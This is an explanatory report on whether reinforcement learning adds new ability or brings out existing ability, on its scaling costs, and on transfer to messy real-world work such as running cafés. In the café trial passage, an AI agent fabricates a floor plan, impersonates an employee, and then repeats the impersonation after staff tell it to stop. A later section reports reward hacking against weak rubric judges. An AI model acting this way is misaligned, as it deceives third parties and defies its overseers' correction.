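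The source of a gain matters to a forecaster because some gains run out sooner than others. Elicitation can only bring out what the model has already learned, so its gains end once the model uses that knowledge reliably, and resume only when the developer builds a better starting model. The first large increase in thinking time can't be repeated, and each later increase makes every answer more expensive. Elicitation and longer thinking are therefore likely to produce one-time jumps in ability (level shifts), whereas training that keeps adding ability could make progress faster (a rate shift).

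### Counting successes over many attempts

To tell new ability from elicitation, researchers give the model as it was before reinforcement learning (the base model) many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

In practice nobody knows p. Researchers generate n attempts, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and calculate how often a random selection of k attempts would include a success:

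estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n.

Suppose that a test has two problems. The base model solves the first on 10% of attempts and the second on 2%. Reinforcement learning raises the first figure to 60% but lowers the second to 0.1%, because the model now favours a method that works only on the first problem. The averages over the two problems are:

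| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 30% |
| 8 | 36% | 50% |
| 32 | 72% | 52% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

Training made the model five times as likely to succeed on one attempt, but with 256 attempts it solves less than before. The second problem had little chance to influence the training because, at a success rate of 2%, all eight attempts in a group fail 85% of the time, and the standard algorithm learns nothing from such a group.

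Pass@256 assumes that a perfect marker picks out the right attempt. OpenAI's o1-ioi had no such marker at the programming olympiad. Pass@256 therefore measures whether a model can produce a right answer in 256 attempts, rather than whether a user would receive it. Elicitation can be very useful in practice, even if it doesn't add to the problems a model can solve.

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In one experiment they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 olympiad-level mathematics problems and tested it on 821 others:

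| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled pass@1 but hardly changed pass@256. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. Six different algorithms produced similar pass@256 scores, between 67.0% and 69.7%, which were close to the base model's score.

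A model given 256 attempts might reach some correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. In GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the base model produced at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of 25 such problems. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved all 19 problems that the trained model solved, and four more.

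A smaller experiment gave a similar result. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) identified 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B answered incorrectly before training and correctly afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's worked solutions clearly beat its base model across the whole range of k. A model of that size could therefore gain ability that the reinforcement learning in these experiments did not add.

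This is good evidence about short training runs on models of up to 32 billion parameters, but it doesn't show what longer training would do. The run in the table used about 460,000 attempts, compared with 5.3 million for R1-Zero.

### Problems the base model never solved

The 2025 paper *ProRL* reported that its method, which continues reinforcement learning for much longer, extended what a model could solve on tasks where the base model was weak. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on ProRL, checked two ProRL models question by question, with thousands of attempts at most questions.

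The later ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, 39 of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, the earlier ProRL model was right on 96% of single attempts, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, the earlier ProRL model still led at the largest number of attempts tested. ProRL's claim therefore holds for some tasks, although the later model lost more questions than it gained overall.

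The clearest case of new ability comes from an artificial task. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) adapted an old computer game about sorting robots into programming puzzles with a newly invented syntax. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the test puzzles in one family, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed too, because no attempt earned a reward.

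Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for each test case that a program passed, until the model occasionally wrote a complete solution. They then switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps before rising suddenly, and the trained model eventually solved the whole family. In separate transfer tests on programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar skills, but did poorly when a problem needed a different kind of solution.

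The jump from 0% to 100% is hard to explain as elicitation of existing ability. But it depended on a reward that gave credit for partial progress, and it occurred in a single family of puzzles.

Two studies from 2026 help explain how training can add and remove solutions at the same time. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that if a model solves a problem in one of every eight attempts, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is already practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise this figure, but it does strengthen the model's preference for its usual methods. Standard training spends most of its updates on problems like this.

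After Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. They then updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, which their version of the algorithm can learn from because it penalises every wrong answer. This raised pass@256 on the difficult tests above the base model's level.

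In *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found both effects within a single run. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on easy or hard mathematics problems. The base model's pass@128 on OlympiadBench was 68.8%. Training on easy problems lowered it to 66.4%, and training on hard ones raised it to 69.9%. As training on hard problems continued from 512 to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell because the model forgot easier problems, but pass@128 on problems the base model had never solved kept rising.

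Yue and colleagues and ProRL can therefore both be right. A fall in pass@256 means that losses exceed gains, but there may still be some gains. Whether a problem counts as "never solved" also depends on how many attempts the base model gets. The base model could fail a problem 256 times and still have a success rate of about 1% on it, so some apparently new solutions may be ones it could already find, but only rarely.

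Other results from 2026 suggest that the training recipe matters a lot:

- Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that ordinary RLVR changed average pass@256 by −0.5 points across five models. Their own method raised it by 9.8 points over the base models. It began each of three rounds with a teacher's worked solutions to 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability, so reinforcement learning can't take all the credit.
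- Yu, Jang and Yu (2026), in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, found that ordinary training raised average pass@k from 37.3% to 48.2% in one small model and from 51.2% to 58.3% in another. But they allowed only 8 or 64 attempts in this comparison, and base models may need more than that to catch up. In a separate test with 256 attempts, making more training attempts at each hard problem raised pass@k, while doing the same with easy problems lowered it.

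### When reliability becomes a new ability

The line between new and existing ability is also less sharp than pass@k implies. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can solve problems that were out of reach by becoming more reliable at steps it could already do, because the success rates of the steps multiply. Suppose a solution needs 50 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the whole solution about once in 70,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training raises reliability to 99% per step, the model succeeds 61% of the time.

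The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now do something it could almost never do before. This matters for time horizons because longer tasks usually have more steps. If errors are independent and the model never repairs them, halving a small per-step error rate roughly doubles the number of steps it can complete at a given success rate. This kind of improvement could continue for a long time, so forecasters should not assume that all gains from elicitation are one-time.

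Reinforcement learning may still reach a limit if the model lacks a suitable method. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes an experiment in which models first learned to solve problems by reasoning forwards, backwards or in both ways. Reinforcement learning helped models that knew one strategy extend it from two-to-five-step problems to six-to-nine-step problems, but their accuracy then levelled off at about 50% to 60%. The model that knew both strategies did not gain a third, but it did better because it learned which of the two suited each kind of problem.

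### How much comes from longer thinking

Longer chains of thought also help reasoning models get more answers right. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, argues that the longer chains account for most of the gain when a developer first turns an ordinary model into a reasoning model.

Ord's example compares Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model that Anthropic probably built from it. He plotted their accuracy on AIME problems against the number of tokens they used. Sonnet 3.6 was only slightly below the trend line for Sonnet 3.7, so reinforcement learning seemed to add little when both models used the same number of tokens. Accuracy rose much more when Sonnet 3.7 used about 30 times as many tokens.

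This comparison shows that most of the gain needed longer answers, but it doesn't show that length alone would have produced it. Ord says that reinforcement learning made the longer chains of thought productive. Sonnet 3.6 might have gained little from 30 times as many tokens. When two changes work only in combination, there is no single correct way to divide the gain between them.

The difference in cost between reinforcement learning and longer thinking is easier to establish. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models. Using 30 times as many tokens makes an answer about 30 times as expensive, and the developer or customer pays this for every answer.

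### Reading the slope of OpenAI's charts

Ord's second estimate is of how much further improvement a developer can get from more reinforcement learning. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of the model's AIME accuracy. One plotted accuracy against the computing power used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the computing power used to answer each question. Both horizontal axes were logarithmic, so equal distances represented equal multiples of computing power, and both covered roughly a 100-fold range.

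On the chart for thinking time, accuracy rose from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. On the chart for reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. Ord treats the second slope as half the first, so raising accuracy from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times as much thinking time.

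The estimate is sensitive to rounding. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds exactly 16.5 points, gaining 60 points would take 3.6 such increases, or about 4,300 times as much computing power. A later OpenAI chart covering both o1 and o3 showed accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies that a 60-point gain would take about 7,400 times as much. These differences don't change the general conclusion, because all three estimates are far above 100.

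Early increases in reinforcement learning were cheap because developers started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning costs 1% as much as the original training on text, a tenfold increase raises the total cost by only 9%. Once the two cost the same, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart that xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point. In November 2025, Ord thought developers might manage another 10-fold or 100-fold increase, after which cheap gains from scaling up reinforcement learning would end.

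Ord's charts measure how much more accurate one company's models become on one mathematics contest as they use more computing power. They can't show how much developers will gain from better algorithms, training problems or base models, any of which could raise accuracy without more computing power. The faster trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index includes data from the ten months after his article, which counts against an immediate collapse in progress. But the trend is an average, so it can hide a recent slowdown, and the index doesn't show what caused the gains.

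### Whether AI work is becoming too expensive

If most progress had come from longer thinking, AI work might be getting more expensive relative to human work. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in 2026, using METR's tasks, that the cost of AI work had stayed at about 3% of the human cost. At that ratio, if a person charges $100 an hour, AI would cost about $3 for a task that takes the person one hour and about $48 for one that takes 16 hours.

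The cost of running the AI still grows 16-fold in this example. So Ord may be right that harder tasks require more computation, even though AI remains cheap compared with the people who would otherwise do the work. Redwood's result is stronger evidence against the idea that the gains have come from making AI less affordable.

A steady ratio can't show where the gains came from either, because the number of tokens per task could have risen steeply while the price of each token fell. The ratio also can't be used to test Ord's forecast about training, since a model can be cheap to run even if it was very expensive to train. The 3% figure may not apply outside software work.

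Another objection to Ord is that developers can use extra thinking time to produce training data. They can let a model make long or repeated attempts, keep the successful ones, and train the model to produce such solutions more directly. AlphaGo Zero improved this way, by searching through possible moves and training its network to predict the ones the search favoured. RLVR does something similar when one attempt in eight succeeds and training reinforces that attempt.

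The results from Chen and colleagues give a rough idea of how much computation this can save. On OlympiadBench, their base model solved 28.5% of problems with one attempt and 38.5% with two. After ordinary reinforcement learning, it solved 39.6% with one. Training therefore helped about as much as giving the base model a second attempt and a perfect marker to choose the better answer. The comparison came out nearly the same on MATH-500 and the 2025 AIME.

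This process can keep producing progress only if the improved model uses its next round of long thinking to solve problems it could not solve before. Ordinary training often hinders this by repeating problems the model can already solve, although concentrating on harder problems helps. Each round also needs a reliable way to tell which long attempts succeeded. Neither the small experiments nor Ord's charts can show how many times a leading developer could repeat the cycle.

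## Whether gains on checkable tasks reach messy work

Most paid work lacks the reliable check that reinforcement learning needs. A café manager who orders too much bread and loses a regular customer may still have a profitable week, and nobody can tell her afterwards which of her decisions were right. Researchers call such work messy, meaning that its goals are unclear, feedback is slow or missing, and no program can judge success. The transfer experiments stayed close to tasks that a program or a judging model can mark, so evidence about messy work comes mostly from trials in which finished models attempt realistic jobs.

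### What separates a benchmark task from a job

Benchmark tasks usually have clear goals, fast feedback, short durations, all the necessary context and automatic scoring. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) includes a typical example from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents. The agent must write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The prompt lists the features to leave out, describes how the hidden tests work, and requires the replacement to run at least 5,000 times as fast as the original. A colleague wanting the same thing would probably say the program was too slow and leave the programmer to work out the rest.

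RLVR needs some of these properties much more than others. Automatic scoring is essential, and it requires a clear goal, because someone must decide what counts as success before writing the verifier. But the model doesn't have to see the whole goal, so a developer can give it a vague request and score the result against hidden criteria.

Fast feedback and short tasks make training practical. R1-Zero's training used 5.3 million attempts. A developer running 10,000 real cafés at once would need about ten years to collect that many week-long attempts. A simulated café can run much faster, but the model may then learn the quirks of the simulation. Long tasks also make each reward less informative, because a single score covers thousands of decisions.

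RLVR depends less on supplied context than on a clear goal and a measurable result. A developer can scatter the relevant facts across thousands of files and still reward the right answer. Developers can therefore train directly on some kinds of messiness, such as missing context, but unclear goals and unmeasurable results are much harder to train on.

Wiblin says METR and others have found that the density of feedback best predicts where AI improves fastest. Programming has very dense feedback, but AI developers also put more effort into it than into any other skill, so some of its fast progress may come from that effort.

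Missing context also affects the human completion times used for comparison. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens the time horizon to what a person with little context, such as a new hire, could do. Wiblin thinks someone who knew the software well might need only a tenth of the time in some cases. A 16-hour horizon would then correspond to less than two hours of that person's work.

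### Time horizons outside software

*How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, July 2025) compares METR's software results with those from other domains. METR used published results, including scores on nine benchmarks, and ran almost no new tests. Where a benchmark had only an overall score, METR assumed that success fell with task length about as steeply as on its own tasks, then calculated the time horizon that would produce that score.

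| Domain | 50% time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving software | Measured differently | About 20 months |

At a doubling time of four months, a horizon that is 50 times shorter is about 23 months behind, which matches METR's estimate of about two years for computer use. The gap may also have had a narrow cause. OSWorld, the paper that introduced one of the computer-use tests, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks.

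Later scores don't suggest that computer use stalled. Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* reported that the best systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, while people scored about 73% and took a median of 112 seconds per task. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both scored about 73% on OSWorld 2, according to Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*. The two versions differ, so the human score on the first can't serve as a baseline for the second.

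Similar growth rates across domains are weak evidence of transfer, because developers were working on many of these domains at once. Nearly all of METR's data also came from benchmarks. Even OSWorld, which tests computer use rather than programming, has tasks with clear goals and automatic scores. METR said it did not know how large the gap was between performance on benchmarks and on real tasks, or whether performance on real tasks was also improving more slowly. It also said its data hardly covered the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

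### Code that passes the tests but fails review

Software lets researchers keep the task the same and change only how they judge the result. Programmers submit changes to a shared project as pull requests, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge them. Automatic tests can check whether the code works, but maintainers also care whether other people can understand and maintain it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the maintainers an average of 1.3 hours. The agent passed the hidden tests 38% of the time, but METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its pull requests by hand and judged none ready to merge.

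Four of those 15 had passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one still got the main function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original work took. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that the agent had done a useful part of the job.

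METR took the tasks from an earlier trial in which AI tools slowed down experienced developers. That slowdown was puzzling because Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour on METR's benchmark. Part of the slowdown may have come from the work needed to repair code that already passes its tests. However, both projects had unusually strict standards, and METR used a basic agent with little tuning.

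METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) repeated the test on a larger scale with actual maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five AI models and 47 human pull requests that the projects had already merged, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They accepted only 68% of the human pull requests, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with 34% acceptance would therefore score 50%.

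After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI pull requests that passed the tests. The models had only one attempt, while a human programmer can usually revise the code after a reviewer complains. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of meeting the standard, and thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems.

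METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than Claude Opus 4 on code quality, although almost the same number of their pull requests passed the tests (61 for GPT-5 and 60 for Claude Opus 4). A forecaster who looked only at the automatic scores would have missed this difference.

Cognition built its FrontierCode benchmark to score solutions as a maintainer would judge them. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours on each task, and a solution that fails any essential requirement gets zero. Some requirements are unstated, such as fixing the same bug elsewhere in the code when the request mentions only one instance. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has an interest in how people measure this work.

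| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% |

The second version, from October 2026, has larger tasks and more requirements, so lower scores are to be expected. But the spread between these four models also grew, from 10 points to 28. The harder tasks may separate strong models from weaker ones better, or some developers may have prepared more closely for the older kind of task. The scores also depend on the software around each model, since Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* lists several agent harnesses for the earlier version's results.

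A merged pull request can still cause problems later. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) studied 1,210 merged bug fixes by AI agents and concluded that acceptance did not reliably indicate good code. Human code has problems too. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents in real projects and found that, on several measures of quality and maintenance, the agents differed more from one another than from people.

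### From office assignments to a real café

Trials outside programming range from single office assignments to real businesses. Most of the figures below come from Wiblin's July 2026 review, but the AA-Briefcase figure comes from The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

| Trial | Who or what grades it | Human comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval: assignments from 44 professions | People at first, AI models later | Experts do the same assignments | Graders prefer the human answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time |
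| AA-Briefcase: office projects lasting several weeks | List of criteria, plus comparisons between models | None in the score | Claude Fable 5 meets every criterion on 3% of tasks |
| Vending-Bench 2: a simulated vending machine | Money at the end | Creators estimate over $60,000 for a good player | About $10,000, from a start of $500 |
| AI Village: projects such as fundraising | No fixed score | None | $2,000 for charity; 23 people at a live event |
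| Andon Labs' café in Stockholm | Bank balance | No matching café with a human manager | From $18,000 to $2,000 in two months |
| Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco | Bank balance | No matching shop with a human manager | From $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months |

When OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, graders preferred the best models' work to the experts' about 40% of the time. People with at least 14 years of experience designed the assignments. The later figure looks like a complete reversal, but it came from AI graders, and people might judge the models' work less favourably. Less than a year earlier, however, AI graders had also preferred the experts' work, so Wiblin is confident that much of the improvement is real.

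The latest GDPval results can't show how far models are from people. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, in which a panel of judges compares pairs of answers to 220 tasks. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets the scale by giving DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1,600 points. The company ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, with 1,866. If the points work like chess ratings, Opus would win about 82% of comparisons with the DeepSeek model, but its score doesn't measure how often it would beat a professional.

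GDPval also leaves out much of the job, because each prompt supplies all the facts the model needs. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis made this criticism when it released the GDPx benchmark on 2 November 2026. In one GDPx exercise, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model must find the relevant facts in about 2,000 files. Nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. menow.fr's *Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score, 12%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%.

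GDPval answers are graded on whether they are better than a person's, while GDPx work is graded against a fixed standard. The fall from over 95% on GDPval to 12% on GDPx therefore doesn't measure the effect of missing context. A low GDPx score shows that models are far below human ability only if people would do much better on the same eight-hour assignments. Safety filters also lowered some models' scores in cybersecurity and biology.

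Models scored much higher on another test from November 2026 that involved work with difficult files. Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis built the test, MKA, from 200 tasks that would take a specialist three to eight hours, such as finding contradictions between the floor plans and elevations of a five-storey building. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 met 56.6% of the harder criteria. That figure is a weighted average of requirements met, so it gives credit for partly correct work.

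AA-Briefcase shows how much partial credit matters. If a hypothetical task had 20 independent criteria and a model met each one 84% of the time, it would meet all 20 only 3% of the time. A model can therefore do most of a project well and still almost never finish one without a mistake. AA-Briefcase is hard even with partial credit, since on 31 of its 91 tasks no model met half of the criteria at launch.

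The kinds of mistakes changed as models improved. Weaker models overlooked relevant files or produced unusable documents, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details they could find only by combining several sources. A busy manager would notice an unusable document at once but might miss a subtle error, so better models may still need careful supervision.

Vending-Bench 2 resembles messy work in that the model has to set a strategy over a long period and can choose among many actions. But the final balance gives an exact score, so developers could train on similar simulations. The best results rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year, although some newer models earned less because their developers had trained them to avoid cut-throat tactics. The human figure of $60,000 is an estimate of what a good player would earn, and the best strategy includes odd tactics such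 as persuading suppliers to hand over stock for almost nothing.

The AI Village gives models access to the real world, where their achievements have been modest. Besides the fundraising and the event, they sold $200 worth of merchandise and found 39 participants for an experiment. Earlier models often lost track of what they were doing, and people had to step in. Newer models do better but spend too much time planning. The projects, the models and the software all changed, so results from different years are weak evidence of the rate of improvement.

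Andon Labs went furthest by putting AI models in charge of two real businesses. At a café in Stockholm, an agent called Mona hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied for permission to put tables outside. It also made up the café's floor plan for that application, ordered 120 eggs when the café had no way to cook them, and sometimes missed the deadline for ordering food. When it applied for an alcohol licence, it impersonated an Andon Labs employee. After staff told it to stop, it tried again under another employee's name.

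The café had sold about $10,400 worth of coffee and pastries by July 2026, but it was losing about $8,000 a month and had $2,000 left, enough for about a week. Luna, a Claude-based agent, manages the San Francisco shop, which lost about $10,000 a month, mostly because of rent. The agent handled daily operations fairly well but gave almost no thought to long-term strategy.

Most new cafés with human managers also fail, so two unprofitable businesses are weak evidence that the agents are worse than ordinary managers. They are better evidence of which parts of the job models can do. Human staff still made the coffee and could catch the agents' mistakes, which could have hidden some of the agents' weaknesses. A fairer comparison would run several similar cafés, some with human managers, for more than a few months.

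### Who gets the credit for the coding agents of late 2025

Better results on messy work don't show that training on checkable tasks caused them, because the software around a model can improve at the same time. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop". Two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. In between, Anthropic had released both a new model, Claude Opus 4.5, and a major update to Claude Code, the software that lets the model edit files and run programs. Users reported that the two together could build whole apps in 10 or 20 hours from one short prompt.

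Wiblin (2026) argued in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that the broad transfer many people had hoped for from reasoning training had not appeared. During 2025, models became much better at mathematics and programming but still couldn't reliably book a flight or organise an event. He attributed any improvement in agents by January 2026 mostly to Anthropic training them directly on long, independent tasks.

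By July, Wiblin had a broader explanation. Developers had used more data and computing power, and the models had become less likely to make a mistake at each step. Eventually the models failed so rarely that users could hand over a well-specified task faster than they could do it themselves. On this account, a steady improvement in reliability looked to users like a sudden breakthrough.

*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* attributes much of the improvement to harnesses such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Many users got a new model and a better harness at about the same time, so their impressions don't show how much each contributed.

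These explanations lead to different forecasts:

| Main cause of the gain | How to test it | What to expect next |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer from mathematics and short programming tasks | Leave long tasks out of the training and see whether the gain remains | Gains in other messy work at little extra cost |
| Direct training on long tasks | Leave long tasks out and see whether the gain disappears | Gains wherever developers build suitable training |
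| A larger or better base model | Give old and new base models the same further training | Broad jumps when developers train new base models |
| A better harness | Run old and new models in both harnesses | A quick gain for existing models, then slower progress |

Outsiders can test the harness, but only the developer can run the other comparisons. As with reinforcement learning and longer thinking, even a complete test might not give each cause a fixed share of the gain. Suppose the old model succeeds on 20% of projects in the old harness and 30% in the new one, while the new model succeeds on 35% and 60%. The new harness adds 10 percentage points with the old model and 25 with the new one.

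In METR's comparison, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 passed about the same number of tests, but their code differed in quality. If learning to pass tests automatically produced good engineering habits, the quality should have been similar. The difference suggests that something else in how the companies built the models mattered, possibly direct training on code quality. The cause could also be a difference in the base models, so this is only weak evidence against transfer.

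Coding agents are also a poor test of whether gains reach the messiest work. A request to build an app may be vague, but the agent can run the app, see whether it crashes and try again. Success at running a café would be better evidence of transfer, because that work offers far fewer such checks. But the evidence would be weaker if the developer had trained its model on simulated businesses, which it could have done without saying so.

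### Whether the gap is closing

Models are clearly getting better at messy work, but forecasters need to know whether performance on it is catching up with performance on clean tasks. Wiblin regards this as one of the most important open questions about when AI will have large effects on society. Existing trials can't show whether this is happening because their results have no common scale. For example, there is no obvious way to compare an extra $9,000 from a vending machine with an extra 20 points on a mathematics test.

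The gap between a model's success rates on clean and messy tasks can widen by one measure and narrow by another. Suppose the model's success rate rises from 50% to 80% on clean tasks and from 5% to 20% on messy ones. The difference grows from 45 percentage points to 60, but the model goes from being ten times as likely to succeed on a clean task to four times as likely.

Time horizons put many domains on one scale, but they work only where longer tasks are harder for models. METR found that the length of a video hardly affected how well models answered questions about it. Price was no better as a measure of difficulty, since o1's success on freelance programming jobs wasn't significantly related to what they paid. In some work, such as running a café, it isn't clear where one task ends and the next begins.

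Pull requests come closest to a fair comparison, because METR had the same code graded by both maintainers and automatic tests. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, which suggests a widening gap. But the standard error was 5.5 points, and when METR kept only the models that were the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, maintainers' scores rose faster than test scores. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out just before the agents that changed Karpathy's mind.

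Trials of how much AI helps real programmers have also become harder to run. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that many developers now have agents working on several tasks at once, so the time spent on any one task is no longer a good measure. METR is therefore changing its method.

Timelines depend heavily on how fast the horizon for messy work grows, which is unknown. Suppose it is now 50 times shorter than the horizon for software. If it doubles every four months, it will reach the present software horizon in about two years. If it doubles every eight months, that will take nearly four years, and at the 20-month doubling time METR found for self-driving, it will take more than nine.

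## Why timelines could shorten even if transfer is weak

General AI could still arrive soon even if skill at checkable tasks spreads only slowly to messy work. A developer might train its model directly on every important kind of work, so that little has to transfer. Or it might train the model to do AI research and count on faster research to supply whatever is missing.

Toner asked how far automatic grading can spread and how much skill carries over to other work. She argued that AI could keep advancing rapidly only if the answer to at least one of these questions was favourable. Both questions help to test the two plans.

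Her own guess combined the two. She thought developers would find automatic graders for a small share of the work people want from AI, and that training on that work would generalise enough that each further field would need only a few hundred or a few thousand hand-made examples. She did not know how broad those fields would be. One set of examples might cover managing an online business, or developers might need separate sets for booking a flight and scheduling a meeting.

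Outsiders often can't tell whether a new product's abilities come from large-scale training on its own tasks or from transfer. OpenAI trained Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, on browsing tasks made for the purpose. This may have worked because OpenAI found a way to grade such tasks on a large scale, or because earlier training on mathematics and code left the model needing only a little practice at browsing.

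### Letting a model do the marking

A judging model may be able to assess work it couldn't produce, just as someone who can't draw can still recognise an amateurish logo. Researchers call this the generation-verification gap. Toner points out that developers can only find out whether a judging model works in a particular field by trying it.

A rubric makes the judging model's job easier by splitting quality into separate criteria, each with a weight. Suppose a patient asks about taking a painkiller with a blood thinner. The rubric might give 5 points for naming the risk of bleeding and 3 for saying when to call a doctor, and set a penalty of 2 for recommending a dose without asking about other illnesses. The judging model decides whether each criterion applies, and the reward is

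reward = (weights of good criteria met + weights of bad criteria avoided) ÷ sum of all weights

An answer that names the risk, leaves out the doctor and avoids the bad advice scores (5 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.7. Training then proceeds as before, with a reward of 0.7 instead of the usual 0 or 1. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) treats RLVR as the special case where the rubric's only criterion is that the answer matches the correct one.

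Weak judges make this training go wrong. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions and compared the judge's marks with those of a panel of three leading models not used in training. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rewards kept rising while the panel's marks levelled off. Among the medical criteria that the judge newly marked as met, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over the run. The judge often gave full credit when an answer satisfied only half of a two-part criterion.

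A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, kept that share between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. But it could not make up for what the rubric left out. Graders preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but the original model's when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. This is a serious problem for messy work, because whoever writes the rubric has to foresee how an answer could be bad.

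Results are better where a right answer exists but a simple program can't recognise it. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers are expressions, such as equations or matrices, that can be written correctly in many ways. When a model about 19 times as large marked the attempts without access to the answers, the small model's average on five mathematics contests rose from 35.2% to 43.4%. Training with a rule-based checker that had the answers raised the average only to 35.7%, because the checker could not recognise equivalent expressions.

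The small model also improved on physics problems, from 15.6% to 18.8%, and a related method helped with open-ended requests. These results extend what developers can grade. But "hard to verify" here means hard for a simple program to check. A mathematician could check any of the answers, while nobody could check in the same way whether a café manager chose the right supplier.

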